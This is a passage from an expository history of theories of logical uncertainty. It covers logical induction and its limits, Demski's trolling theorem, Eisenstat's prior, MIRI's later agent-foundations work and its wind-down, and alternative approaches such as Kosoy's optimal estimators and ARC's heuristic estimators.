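MIRI made the result public in September 2016. Yuan, writing for mathematicians, was excited by it and hoped that it might clarify informal arguments from probability, such as Kent Boklan and John Conway's case that there are no Fermat primes beyond the five known. Corfield recalled that in 2003 many people had been sceptical of applying Bayesian ideas to mathematics. He quoted the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture. Morgan had found it paradoxical that experts came to believe the conjecture after William Thurston placed it within a broader one and produced evidence for other parts of the broader conjecture, but this is not paradoxical if unproved statements can have probabilities.

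The 2017 conference paper presents the criterion to researchers on knowledge and rationality, without the proofs or the details of the construction. In it, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way the algorithm revises its probabilities is "not very transparent", and that there may be a more principled account of how a single new proof should change them. Good, Hacking and Garber had all worked on that problem. A logical inductor's probabilities change when a proof arrives, but only because thousands or millions of traders then place different orders.

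The most serious objection to the theory is that nearly all its guarantees hold in the limit or after some finite time that nobody can specify. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had already made this complaint about MIRI's previous papers, and it applies at least as strongly here, because no program can compute how long convergence takes. If a program could compute, for every sentence, a day after which the price stays within $0.25 of its final value, it could use the price on that day to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

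The proof guarantees little about how soon prices improve, as the digits of pi show. If the trader who sells overpriced 7s is thirtieth on the firm's list and never exhausts a budget of $1, its weight is about one in two billion. Since the firm can gain at most $1 and its other traders can lose at most $2 between them, the proof rules out only total profits above roughly $6.4 billion. At a profit of $0.40 a share, the price of a 7 could stay at $0.50 for 16 billion settled digits. If each digit took ten times as long to settle as the one before, the trader would have settled about nine of them by day one billion. The actual prices might improve much sooner, perhaps because of other traders, but the proof does not guarantee it.

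Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Even if its prices for the first trillion days were replaced with nonsense, it would still satisfy the criterion and keep every property in the table that it had before. The criterion therefore rules out no behavior by a reasoner that stops after a finite time, as all real reasoners do. Any assurance about such a reasoner has to come from the particular algorithm it uses.

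Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of this. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and its running time "abysmal". They compare it with Solomonoff's theory, which no computer can carry out, but whose basic scheme of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is shared by many practical methods. They hope that the idea of traders who correct inconsistencies will prove similarly useful. They also expect that economists and game theorists could already use logical inductors in models that now assume omniscience.

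The comparison only partly supports the hope. Practical methods that combine experts often come with bounds on how many mistakes they make after a given number of predictions, so users can tell when to rely on them. In 2016 logical induction had no such bounds. "Logical Induction" showed for the first time that one computable procedure could learn both frequencies and logical relations, but it did not establish how much of this a reasoner could achieve by any particular time.

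## Where MIRI's research went after 2017

A logical inductor's probabilities change when its traders change their orders, and Garrabrant and colleagues had conceded that this is hard to follow. Updating by Bayes' theorem would be more transparent. A mathematician could start with a prior over sentences and condition it on each theorem when she sees the proof, as Garber's scientist does with an implication. By May 2016 Demski had found a serious fault in this plan, which he described in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. Someone who shows the mathematician only correct proofs can move her probability for an undecided sentence up or down as far as he likes by choosing which theorems she sees.

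### How to troll a mathematician

Suppose she treats a and b as independent and gives each a probability of 1/2, so each of the four combinations of true and false has probability 1/4. A proof of "b implies a" rules out the case where b is true and a is false. Three equally likely cases remain, and a is true in two of them, so its probability rises to 2/3. A proof of "a implies b" rules out the case where a is true and b is false, which lowers the probability of a to 1/3. If a and b are both theorems, both implications have proofs, and the troll chooses which one to show her.

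Demski gives the real example of the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. People who learn this may reasonably trust the axiom a little less.

One such proof does little harm, but the troll can always find another. Demski credits the following argument mainly to Garrabrant. It applies to any program that computes its probabilities, obeys the truth-functional laws and gives no theorem a probability of 0. Let a be any sentence to which the program gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

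1. There is a theorem t that has a probability of at most 1/2 on the assumption that a is true. Otherwise, every theorem would have a conditional probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence one below 1/2, and the program could separate the two. No program can do that.
2. The troll shows the program a proof of "a implies t", which is a theorem because t is.
3. This rules out the cases in which a is true and t is false, which held at least half of a's weight. The cases in which a is false keep all their weight, so the odds on a fall by at least half.
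4. The new probabilities also come from a program, so the troll can find another theorem and do it again.

Ten rounds lower a sentence's probability from 50% to below 0.1%. To raise it again, the troll uses proofs of "c implies a", where c is a refutable sentence that the program has not yet recognised as false. He can alternate between the two methods forever, so the probability of an undecidable sentence may never settle. If a sentence has a proof, its probability will settle once the program reaches that proof, but until then the probability may be close to zero.

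Demski worried more about mathematicians trolling themselves than about malicious strangers trolling them. Anyone who searches for proofs has to search in some order, and an unlucky order could have the same effect as a troll.

His own version of the plan conditioned on a sentence having a proof instead of on the sentence itself, and he showed that a troll can manipulate it in much the same way. He wanted Bayesian updates because an agent that decides in advance how to respond to a proof of some sentence should still endorse that decision when the proof arrives, or it will have a motive to rewrite itself beforehand. The theorem implied that this kind of consistency conflicts with resistance to trolls.

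Someone at MIRI suggested that the mathematician should consider who is choosing the proofs. If a person sees only red balls come out of a ball pit but knows that somebody is picking out the red ones, she concludes little about the other colours. Demski could not find a good way to model this. His *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, from the same month, sketches a result suggesting that trolling is fairly easy, since a troll who lacks the computing power to halve the odds each time can take smaller steps instead. By June, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he had come to doubt some of the assumptions behind his version of the plan.

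A logical inductor is not vulnerable to this, because the probability it assigns to each sentence converges whatever order the theorems arrive in. But it does not update by Bayes' theorem, so it was still unclear whether any Bayesian reasoner could do the same.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, found one that could. Demski presented the result in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The construction starts from Demski's 2012 prior, which draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. Eisenstat required only truth-functional consistency, which a program can always check, though this may take exponentially long. He also reinterpreted the random sequence as the order in which truths are revealed to the mathematician. When she sees a proof of "a implies b", she conditions on that sentence coming next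 in the sequence, which is more specific than its being true.

The difference is easiest to see when the troll repeats its trick. After each proof, the random process continues with everything proved so far as its axioms, and it is still just as likely to draw a next. Suppose the troll proves that a implies each of ten other sentences, b₁ to b₁₀. Suppose also that the process draws a, the ten b's and their negations equally often, and draws implications so rarely that we can ignore any the troll has not proved. The probability of a then falls as follows.

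| Implications shown | Ordinary conditioning, all sentences independent at 1/2 | Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

The probability in the last column also has a lower bound. If the process draws a with probability μ(a) at each step, the probability of a is at least μ(a) while a is undecided, because a could always come next. For the same reason, it is at most 1 − μ(not a). In this example μ(a) is about 1/22, so no choice of theorems can push the probability of a below about 4.5%.

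The probabilities also converge. For any sentence, one can choose a finite collection of others so large that the process will almost certainly draw the sentence or its negation before it draws anything undecided from outside the collection. Only finitely many logical relations hold within a finite collection, so the mathematician eventually sees all those she will ever see. After that, later theorems can hardly change the sentence's probability. The limit depends only on which theorems she eventually sees, not on their order, and it is coherent if she eventually sees every logical truth.

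This answers the question about Bayesians, but it protects most sentences only weakly. A reader of Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that, because the values of μ add up to 1, only finitely many sentences can have a floor above any given level. If the process draws a long conjecture once in a trillion draws, the conjecture's floor is one in a trillion, and a troll can still make the mathematician practically certain that the conjecture is false.

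The mathematician also never learns that anybody is selecting the proofs. After a thousand theorems that all count against a, she still expects the next one to come from the same fixed distribution. Another commenter called this way of avoiding trolls "a bit cheaty". She also has no reason to assign a probability of 1/10 to a remote digit of pi, as was true under Demski's original prior. Demski still called logical induction the "gold standard for logical uncertainty".

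*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, from February 2018, looked for an improved version of the prior that draws programs instead of sentences. The same change had earlier made Demski's prior inductively coherent. In March 2020, Demski returned to selected evidence in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, with a mathematical argument that counts against giving Eisenstat's mathematician a richer way to learn. To interpret a true statement fully, a listener must know why the speaker chose it, and in the worst case this requires working out everything the speaker will go on to say.

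### Logical uncertainty as part of a wider problem

In the autumn of 2018 Demski and Garrabrant published "Embedded Agency", an illustrated account of the problems they thought a theory of intelligent agents had to solve. Standard theories treat an agent like a person playing a video game, who sits outside the game, affects it only through the controls, and can in principle have a complete model of it. A robot, however, is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, its environment can alter it, and the world it has to predict includes its own future thoughts.

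Demski and Garrabrant divided the resulting problems into four groups: how such an agent chooses, how it models the world, how it builds or becomes a successor it can trust, and how it keeps its own parts from working against each other. Logical uncertainty belongs mainly to the group on modelling the world. Bayesian learning usually assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, but an agent cannot contain a full description of a world that contains the agent. It also lacks the time to work out all the consequences of the hypotheses it can hold. MIRI had taken up logical uncertainty partly to help agents choose, and the new account showed how much of that problem logical induction had left unsolved.

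Suppose the program that has to choose between a $10 note and a $20 note uses a logical inductor and picks the option with the higher expected payoff, conditional on taking it. The inductor prices "I take the $20 note" at $0.001 and "I take the $20 note and get $20" at $0.0001. The ratio of these prices gives a 10% chance of getting the money. If the alternative is nothing, the program values the $20 note at $2, so it takes the $10 note.

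A trader who spots the mistake can bet on what follows if the program takes the $20 note, but the bet is cancelled if the program leaves it. As long as the program keeps leaving it, nobody makes money by correcting the mistake. The criterion for a logical inductor rules out only mistakes that a trader can exploit, so it allows this one. More computing time won't help, because the program only becomes more certain that it will take the $10 note.

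One remedy is to make the program occasionally choose at random, so that some of these bets pay out. This works for the two notes, but it misleads the program in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If each copy makes its random choices independently, one will occasionally defect while the other cooperates, and the defector will do very well and learn to favor defecting. If it then adopts defection as its policy, so does its copy, and both do worse than before. The random choices showed the effect of one copy departing from the shared policy, but the right decision depends on the effect of changing the policy for both copies.

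### Radical probabilism

In "Radical Probabilism", from August 2020, Demski drew a more general lesson from logical induction about how beliefs should change. He took the name and the central idea from Richard Jeffrey, who had argued that experience need not make anyone certain of anything. In Jeffrey's best-known example, a person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green, without becoming certain of any sentence. Suppose her confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and she thinks the probability that the cloth is her friend's is 0.8 if it is green and 0.2 otherwise. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 as her new probability that it is her friend's.

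Demski went further and allowed changes of belief that fit no such formula, as when a person thinks for an hour. He still required beliefs to obey the laws of probability at each moment, at least as an ideal, and he kept the test of whether a bookmaker can exploit the person over time. But he no longer required every change to come from conditioning on something newly certain. This takes up Hacking's old doubt about the dynamic assumption. It also responds to the trolling theorem, to which the post links, since a reasoner who is free to depart from Bayes' theorem can settle on stable beliefs where a Bayesian might be led back and forth. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Demski granted that one could read the post as "merely an explanation of the older logical induction result", but thought that it marked an important change of perspective. The objection he granted is fair, because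 the new view permits a great deal and gives no rule to follow when a particular proof arrives.

### Garrabrant's later frameworks

Garrabrant meanwhile worked on the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. His Cartesian frames, also from 2020, describe a situation as a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is something its environment could do, and each cell is the world that results. The same world can appear in many tables, depending on what one counts as the agent. Notions such as observation are defined from the table. An agent can observe whether it is raining, for example, if for any two of its options, such as taking an umbrella and leaving it at home, it also has the option of doing one if it rains and the other if it doesn't. The framework keeps the premise of "Embedded Agency" that there is no natural boundary between an agent and its environment.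 It doesn't use probability, so it doesn't address what an agent should believe before it has finished thinking.

In 2021 Garrabrant returned to probability with finite factored sets, which he used to study time. A factorisation of a finite set is a list of ways to divide it into parts, such that choosing one part from each division always leaves exactly one element. For example, the four results of tossing two coins can be factored into "how the first coin fell" and "how the second coin fell". The history of a fact is the smallest collection of these factors that settles it. The first coin's result has one factor in its history, while "the two coins match" has both, so the first counts as earlier than the second. Garrabrant proved that two facts share no factors exactly when they are independent under every way of giving the factors independent probabilities. One can therefore sometimes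 infer an order in time from which facts are independent. Unlike the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which start from a given list of variables, the method considers every way of dividing up the possibilities, including facts that completely determine one another. It still deals with logical relations, but assumes that they are all known, so it doesn't replace logical induction as a theory of limited reasoners.

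### Private research

These theories were only the public part of MIRI's work. MIRI (2017) had announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing with "agent foundations", its name for the programme that had produced logical induction. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the new directions in general terms. MIRI's researchers were writing software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell. They were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. They wanted the resulting systems to be easier to understand and direct.

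Soares gave no technical details, because MIRI had decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He wrote that MIRI was in a hurry, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time it could spend on research. He added that an insight into how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful, and that it was hard to tell in advance which insights would. Researchers who worried about this had found themselves avoiding whole areas of thought, and reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats.

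Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, which makes results more trustworthy but no faster to obtain, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, although it cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph. He could not tell whether MIRI's work would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism and raise money, and thought that MIRI would experience most of these drawbacks in full.

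He used logical induction as an example of what the research was for. Machine learning researchers weren't using it, he wrote, and weren't supposed to. A few years earlier, nobody had been able to write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, even in principle, and now somebody could. He called the theory a clue to why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but not a full answer. He also quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that the institute had tried to make sure the result "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it.

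MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the privacy policy alongside "Embedded Agency", so theoretical work continued to appear in public. Two years later, MIRI reported that the project Soares had been most excited about, the private search for new foundations that began in 2017, had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI gave up on the project partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon it expected very capable AI. In the same report, MIRI named Cartesian frames as one of the two most interesting pieces of its public work that year.

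### The end of the programme at MIRI

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority was now communicating with the public and changing policy, because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time. It had also become somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

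In June 2024 MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. It said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI had considered redirecting the team or letting it operate as a separate group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella. A commenter then asked why an organisation that wanted to buy time would not fund research to use that time. A staff member, who personally thought it good that the research existed, replied that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it.

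MIRI's stated reason was about time, and none of these statements describes an error in logical induction or the theories that followed it. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment research, but wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international effort to suspend work on frontier AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made that case to the public in a book in September 2025. During MIRI's fundraiser later that year, a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time".

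Demski described the change as a researcher who had left MIRI in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, in August 2024. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had opened an account for donations. He planned to go on studying when an agent can trust a successor at least as intelligent as itself, whose behaviour it therefore cannot predict in detail. In its agenda ten years earlier, MIRI had given the same question as a reason to study logical uncertainty. Demski also disagreed with the case for secrecy. In his experience, private research went significantly more slowly because it lacked the feedback that public research gets. It had also never been clear to him what would happen if MIRI found something good enough.

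Some former members of the team applied for funding together through a new network called AFFINE, but they received relatively little, and most had to apply separately. The work has continued on a small scale, with less of it about logical uncertainty. In November 2025 Demski published *Condensation*, a review of Eisenstat's theory of how concepts form. Ordinary compression makes information as short as possible. Demski explains in *Condensation and Relevance* that, in Eisenstat's theory, a good set of concepts also sorts the information so that one can answer a typical question from a small part of it. That December, *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency, to be held at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with room for about 35 people.

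## Other theories of bounded reasoning since 2016

Logical induction gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, but nobody can run its algorithm, and its guarantees may take any length of time to apply. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems, objects that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. Other researchers have tried to do better by assigning numbers to classes of questions, decisions, or quantities about which someone has offered an argument, rather than to sentences.

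### Estimates whose errors no fast program can predict

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a bet. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers you ten to one that the number is composite. Neither of you can factor it in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime, and ruling out those three divisors multiplies the figure by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which gives about 22%. At that probability a $1 stake gains $1.42 on average, so you take the bet, but you lose because the number is 271 × 28,099.

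Kosoy assigns probabilities to the answers to questions drawn at random from a class in which every question has a definite answer. For each size k, the problem specifies how likely each question is to be drawn. Such a class is much narrower than the set of all sentences in a formal language. A calculation of known length settles the bet on the licence plate, but a bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" might never be settled. Kosoy doubts that such sentences have meaningful probabilities.

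An estimator is a program that answers in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a lower average squared error, apart from a difference that vanishes as k grows. If nothing distinguishes the questions in a class, the average squared error is lowest when the estimate equals the fraction of them whose answer is "yes". If that fraction is 22%, an estimate of 0.22 has an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.22 for an estimate of 0 and 0.25 for an estimate of 0.5.

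A closely related condition requires that, for any fast program S that outputs a number for each question, the average of (estimate − truth) × S be close to zero. Suppose someone assigns a 22% chance of being prime to every number that is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Checking for divisibility by 7 reveals that her estimate is too high for the one in seven of these numbers that are divisible by 7, and too low for the rest, which have about a 26% chance of being prime. She can improve her estimates by adding this check. No fast program can improve an optimal estimator's estimates in this way.

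The licence plate example illustrates a person's limits more than a computer's. Mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for primes since 2002, so an optimal polynomial-time estimator would give nearly every number a probability close to 0 or 1. A better example comes from cryptography's one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If such functions exist, Kosoy shows how to build yes-or-no questions about their inputs for which the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimate, even though each question has a definite answer.

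Kosoy proves that optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. They are calibrated under some technical conditions. They add over mutually exclusive classes and multiply over classes that are independent in a suitable sense. The two natural ways of defining a conditional estimate agree, and any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ only slightly on average. Kosoy also proves that an optimal estimator exists whenever a fast program can generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. This estimator generates a large sample of such questions and answers, runs every sufficiently short program on the sample for a limited time, and applies the program with the lowest squared error to the question at hand.

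The theory fails on the most familiar example in this history. Suppose there is only one question of each size, namely whether the digit of pi in decimal place 10^k is odd. One program always answers 0 and another always answers 1, so for every k one of them is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both, so its error must vanish, and it must in effect compute the digits. If no polynomial-time program can do that, no optimal estimator exists. The two constant programs play the same role as the gamblers in the coin game, who broke the usual guarantees for late answers. The theory gives an estimate of 1/2 only if the question is about a digit drawn at random from a long stretch of pi. Kosoy can handle the original question only by giving the estimator a short string of advice for each size, and for some problems no program can compute the advice.

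### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

Savage's bettor needed a decision more than a probability, and *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) assigns expected rewards directly to decisions. An agent faces an endless series of choices, each among finitely many options. For each choice, the agent picks an option, states how much reward it expects, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not refer to the rewards that other options would have brought.

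Hypotheses compete for the agent's trust. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent is rational in the paper's sense if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its average estimate does not exceed its average reward.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and in those tests the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

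These conditions prevent a mistake that the logical induction criterion allows, in which a program keeps taking a $10 note because it wrongly expects to get nothing from a $20 one. One hypothesis recommends taking the $20 note and predicts a reward of $20. This prediction is correct in every test, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimates are at least $20, and by the first condition it must earn that much on average, so it must take the $20 note almost every time.

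Bets on pi work similarly. In round t the agent chooses between a bet that pays the value of the 2^t-th binary digit of pi, 0 or 1, and a sure payment x. A hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.49 will earn more than it promises on average, provided that the agent's tests don't happen to pick out unusual digits. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises x always earns exactly x. If digits of pi look random to efficient programs, the agent must therefore learn to take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the payment when x is above it. The agent need not choose this way from the start, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify good odds for a single bet on, say, Goldbach's conjecture.

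They build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth, and the highest bidder chooses the option. It pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises more than it delivers loses its wealth. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance each round, which shrinks over time but has an unlimited total, so even a discredited hypothesis is tested again from time to time. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. They also prove that some extra time is necessary except in trivial cases.

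However, the estimates concern only the reward for the chosen option, and the theory does not require them to be consistent with the logical relations among sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether one could add such a requirement.

Leaving out untaken options helps with problems that refer to the agent. In one of their examples, the first option always pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent chooses, the other would have paid more, so a deterministic agent can't keep its regret low. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to choose the first option.

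When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they can settle into cooperating almost all the time, for example if both test defection in the same rounds and so find that it leads to a low payoff. The theorem also allows nearly any other pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves alone, so it doesn't predict cooperation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of learning among several agents, approaches the same situation through prediction. It includes a proof that a predictor can model a world containing itself. The predictor consults an oracle, whose answers must match what the predictor will compute after consulting it. A fixed-point argument, similar to the one used to set prices in logical induction, shows that such an oracle exists. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians,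 discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. FairBot either finds a proof within its search limit or doesn't, and the paper offers logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to the unproved cases.

### Estimating from arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, has worked on describing what a mathematician does when she reads a plausible argument and changes her mind, which neither of these theories describes. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They compare it to a proof checker, which gives no verdict on a claim until it receives a valid proof, whereas a heuristic estimator always gives a number and revises it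 as people supply arguments.

Most such arguments assume that two events are independent, so that their probabilities can be multiplied, if nothing is known about how they are related. The mathematician Terence Tao described this assumption in a 2012 blog post. For example, about 1 in ln N of the numbers up to N are prime, so one expects about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by two. The same reasoning predicts as many pairs of primes that differ by one, unless one takes into account that one number in every such pair is even.

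Christiano and colleagues work through Fermat's last theorem, according to which no power above the second has a solution to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ in positive whole numbers. They estimate the chance of a solution for fourth powers as if nobody had proved anything:

1. Let b be no larger than a. Then a⁴ + b⁴ lies above a⁴ and no higher than 2a⁴. For a = 6, that range contains 1,296 whole numbers. Six of them have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, and one, 7⁴, is a fourth power.
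2. If the two properties are independent, a random number in the range has both with a probability of 6/1,296 × 1/1,296. Over all 1,296 numbers, this gives a chance of about 0.5% that a = 6 yields a solution.
3. Do the same for every other a, and treat the results as independent. The chance that any solution exists comes to 2.8%.

Further arguments then move the estimate.

| Argument added | Estimated chance of a solution |
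|---|---|
| None beyond independence | 2.8% |
| Checking a = 6 finds no solution | 2.3% |
| A solution with a common factor would come from a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Numbers of both forms are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

For cubes, the method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, with about three expected among numbers up to a million, but there are none. The presumption fails because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula. Since no small solution exists, no large one does either, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. The method did better on Euler's conjecture that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. It predicts infinitely many but very sparse exceptions, and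 mathematicians found the first in 1988.

As Christiano and colleagues point out, these probabilities account only for how the numbers might happen to turn out, not for the possibility that someone will find an argument that overturns the estimate. This makes them unsafe as betting odds. For example, the estimate gave a probability of 1 that a solution exists for cubes, but there is none, so anyone who bet everything on it would have lost.

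### Six properties and no estimator

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. If the quantity is already written as a number, the estimate is that number.
2. Estimates combine like averages, so the estimate of 2X + 3Y is twice the estimate of X plus three times that of Y.
3. A proof that X is not negative can be turned into an argument after which the estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
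4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
6. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of X × Y is the product of their separate estimates.

The fourth and sixth are informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it connects two quantities. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies the second and third for logical circuits.

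Simple candidates are easy to rule out. For example, one that estimates each quantity at the midpoint of its best proven lower and upper bounds lacks the second property. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products A × B, A × (1 − B), (1 − A) × B and (1 − A) × (1 − B) equals 1 and the others equal 0, so their sum is provably 1. The candidate therefore estimates the sum at 1. But the best proven bounds on each product are 0 and 1, so it estimates each product at 1/2, and these four estimates add up to 2.

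Another candidate applies the presumption of independence at every step of a logical circuit. In the paper's example, the circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. The method gives each value a 3/8 probability of being 1, so it estimates the probability that the circuit outputs 1 at 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two values depend on a shared input and tend to agree. To correct such errors, Christiano and colleagues designed cumulant propagation, which also tracks the correlations specified in an argument. It often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1, so they considered it inadequate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

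They deliberately left out a seventh property, that every valid argument should improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator guesses 0 for their sum. A proof that A is +1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the correct proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who selects arguments to mislead can usually succeed, much as Demski's troll could with correct proofs. The fifth property removes any effect of the order in which arguments arrive, but it doesn't help if some arguments are left out.

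### Arguments and prices

Unlike a heuristic estimator, a logical inductor wouldn't change its price for the twin prime conjecture just because someone wrote down the argument for it. The price would move only after traders who rely on arguments of this kind had made enough money betting on many claims that such arguments support. Christiano and colleagues accept that an inductor would eventually learn to trust these arguments, because their predictions tend to be accurate. But they see this as an account of how a reasoner comes to trust a method, and they want to describe the method itself.

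An estimator takes an argument as input and updates its estimate immediately, without needing a track record or a long series of similar questions. It is therefore better suited to the problem of old evidence than a logical inductor, in which a new theory must first gain influence through successful bets on open questions.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes an estimator that has a simple argument that a function of n binary digits averages 0, but then computes the function on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Anyone judging by experience would conclude that the average is close to 1. The estimator should instead answer 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero for large n, because it has no argument that the other inputs resemble those hundred. Even if the function always equals 1, the estimator should not answer 1 until it is given an argument that explains why.

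This is a strange rule for someone who has to bet, who would do better to count the hundred cases as evidence, as the Benford test requires for digits of pi. The rule makes more sense for someone who wants to know why a quantity has the value it does. The estimator also depends entirely on the arguments it is given, since it isn't supposed to search for them, whereas a logical inductor needs only a list of theorems. Researchers have constructed logical inductors, but so far they have only listed the properties they want the estimator to have.

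### Errors that the estimator should not foresee

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow the search with another principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In their example, an estimator estimates the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the twenty integers from 101 to 120. With no information about the digits, it should estimate each as 4.5, for a total of 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the total to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. Once all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate is 78, the true sum.

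Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90. If it expected 91, it should already have changed its estimate to 91. Christiano and colleagues call this property iterated estimation. Logical inductors have a similar property, since their price for a sentence stays close to the price they expect it to have later. Christiano and colleagues also propose a stronger condition, error orthogonality, which requires the estimator to expect no correlation between its error on one quantity and its estimate of another. If it expected a correlation, it could use the second estimate to correct the first.

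Both properties concern how the estimator estimates its own output, so it could satisfy iterated estimation trivially, by detecting when it is asked to predict its later estimate and repeating its present one. Formal laws often have such trivial solutions. For example, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) obtains coherent probabilities for arithmetic by taking one definable completion of the axioms and assigning 1 to every sentence in it and 0 to all others. A program can approximate these probabilities in the limit, but they express no uncertainty.

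To rule out tricks, Christiano and colleagues replaced the estimator's own estimate of its errors with their actual average over a known distribution of problems. An estimate f of Y is "accurate" with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f) × X is zero. For example, expressions of the form 2c + 3d, where c and d are independent random numbers that average zero, could each be estimated as 3d. The errors would average zero and be unrelated to the estimate, but they would equal 2c, so anyone who looks at c could predict them. Kosoy's test condition has the same form but covers every fast test, while Christiano and colleagues require accuracy only for a few chosen predictors.

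Even that proved difficult. They considered the average product of several quantities that follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve for many variables. Finding an accurate estimate that is a weighted sum of the predictors turned out to be at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle, which computer scientists believe no fast program can do. They also considered the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, one picks entries so that each row and each column contains exactly one, multiplies them, and adds up the products for every possible selection. They found an estimate that was accurate with respect to three predictors, but it was sometimes negative for tables with only positive entries, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimate avoided this problem but was not accurate. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

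Kosoy had shown that a program can meet such a condition across all fast tests, but only approximately, by searching through programs and learning from samples. ARC wanted estimates that followed from arguments, and on these problems the condition either took too much computation to meet or allowed absurd answers.

### Competing with random sampling

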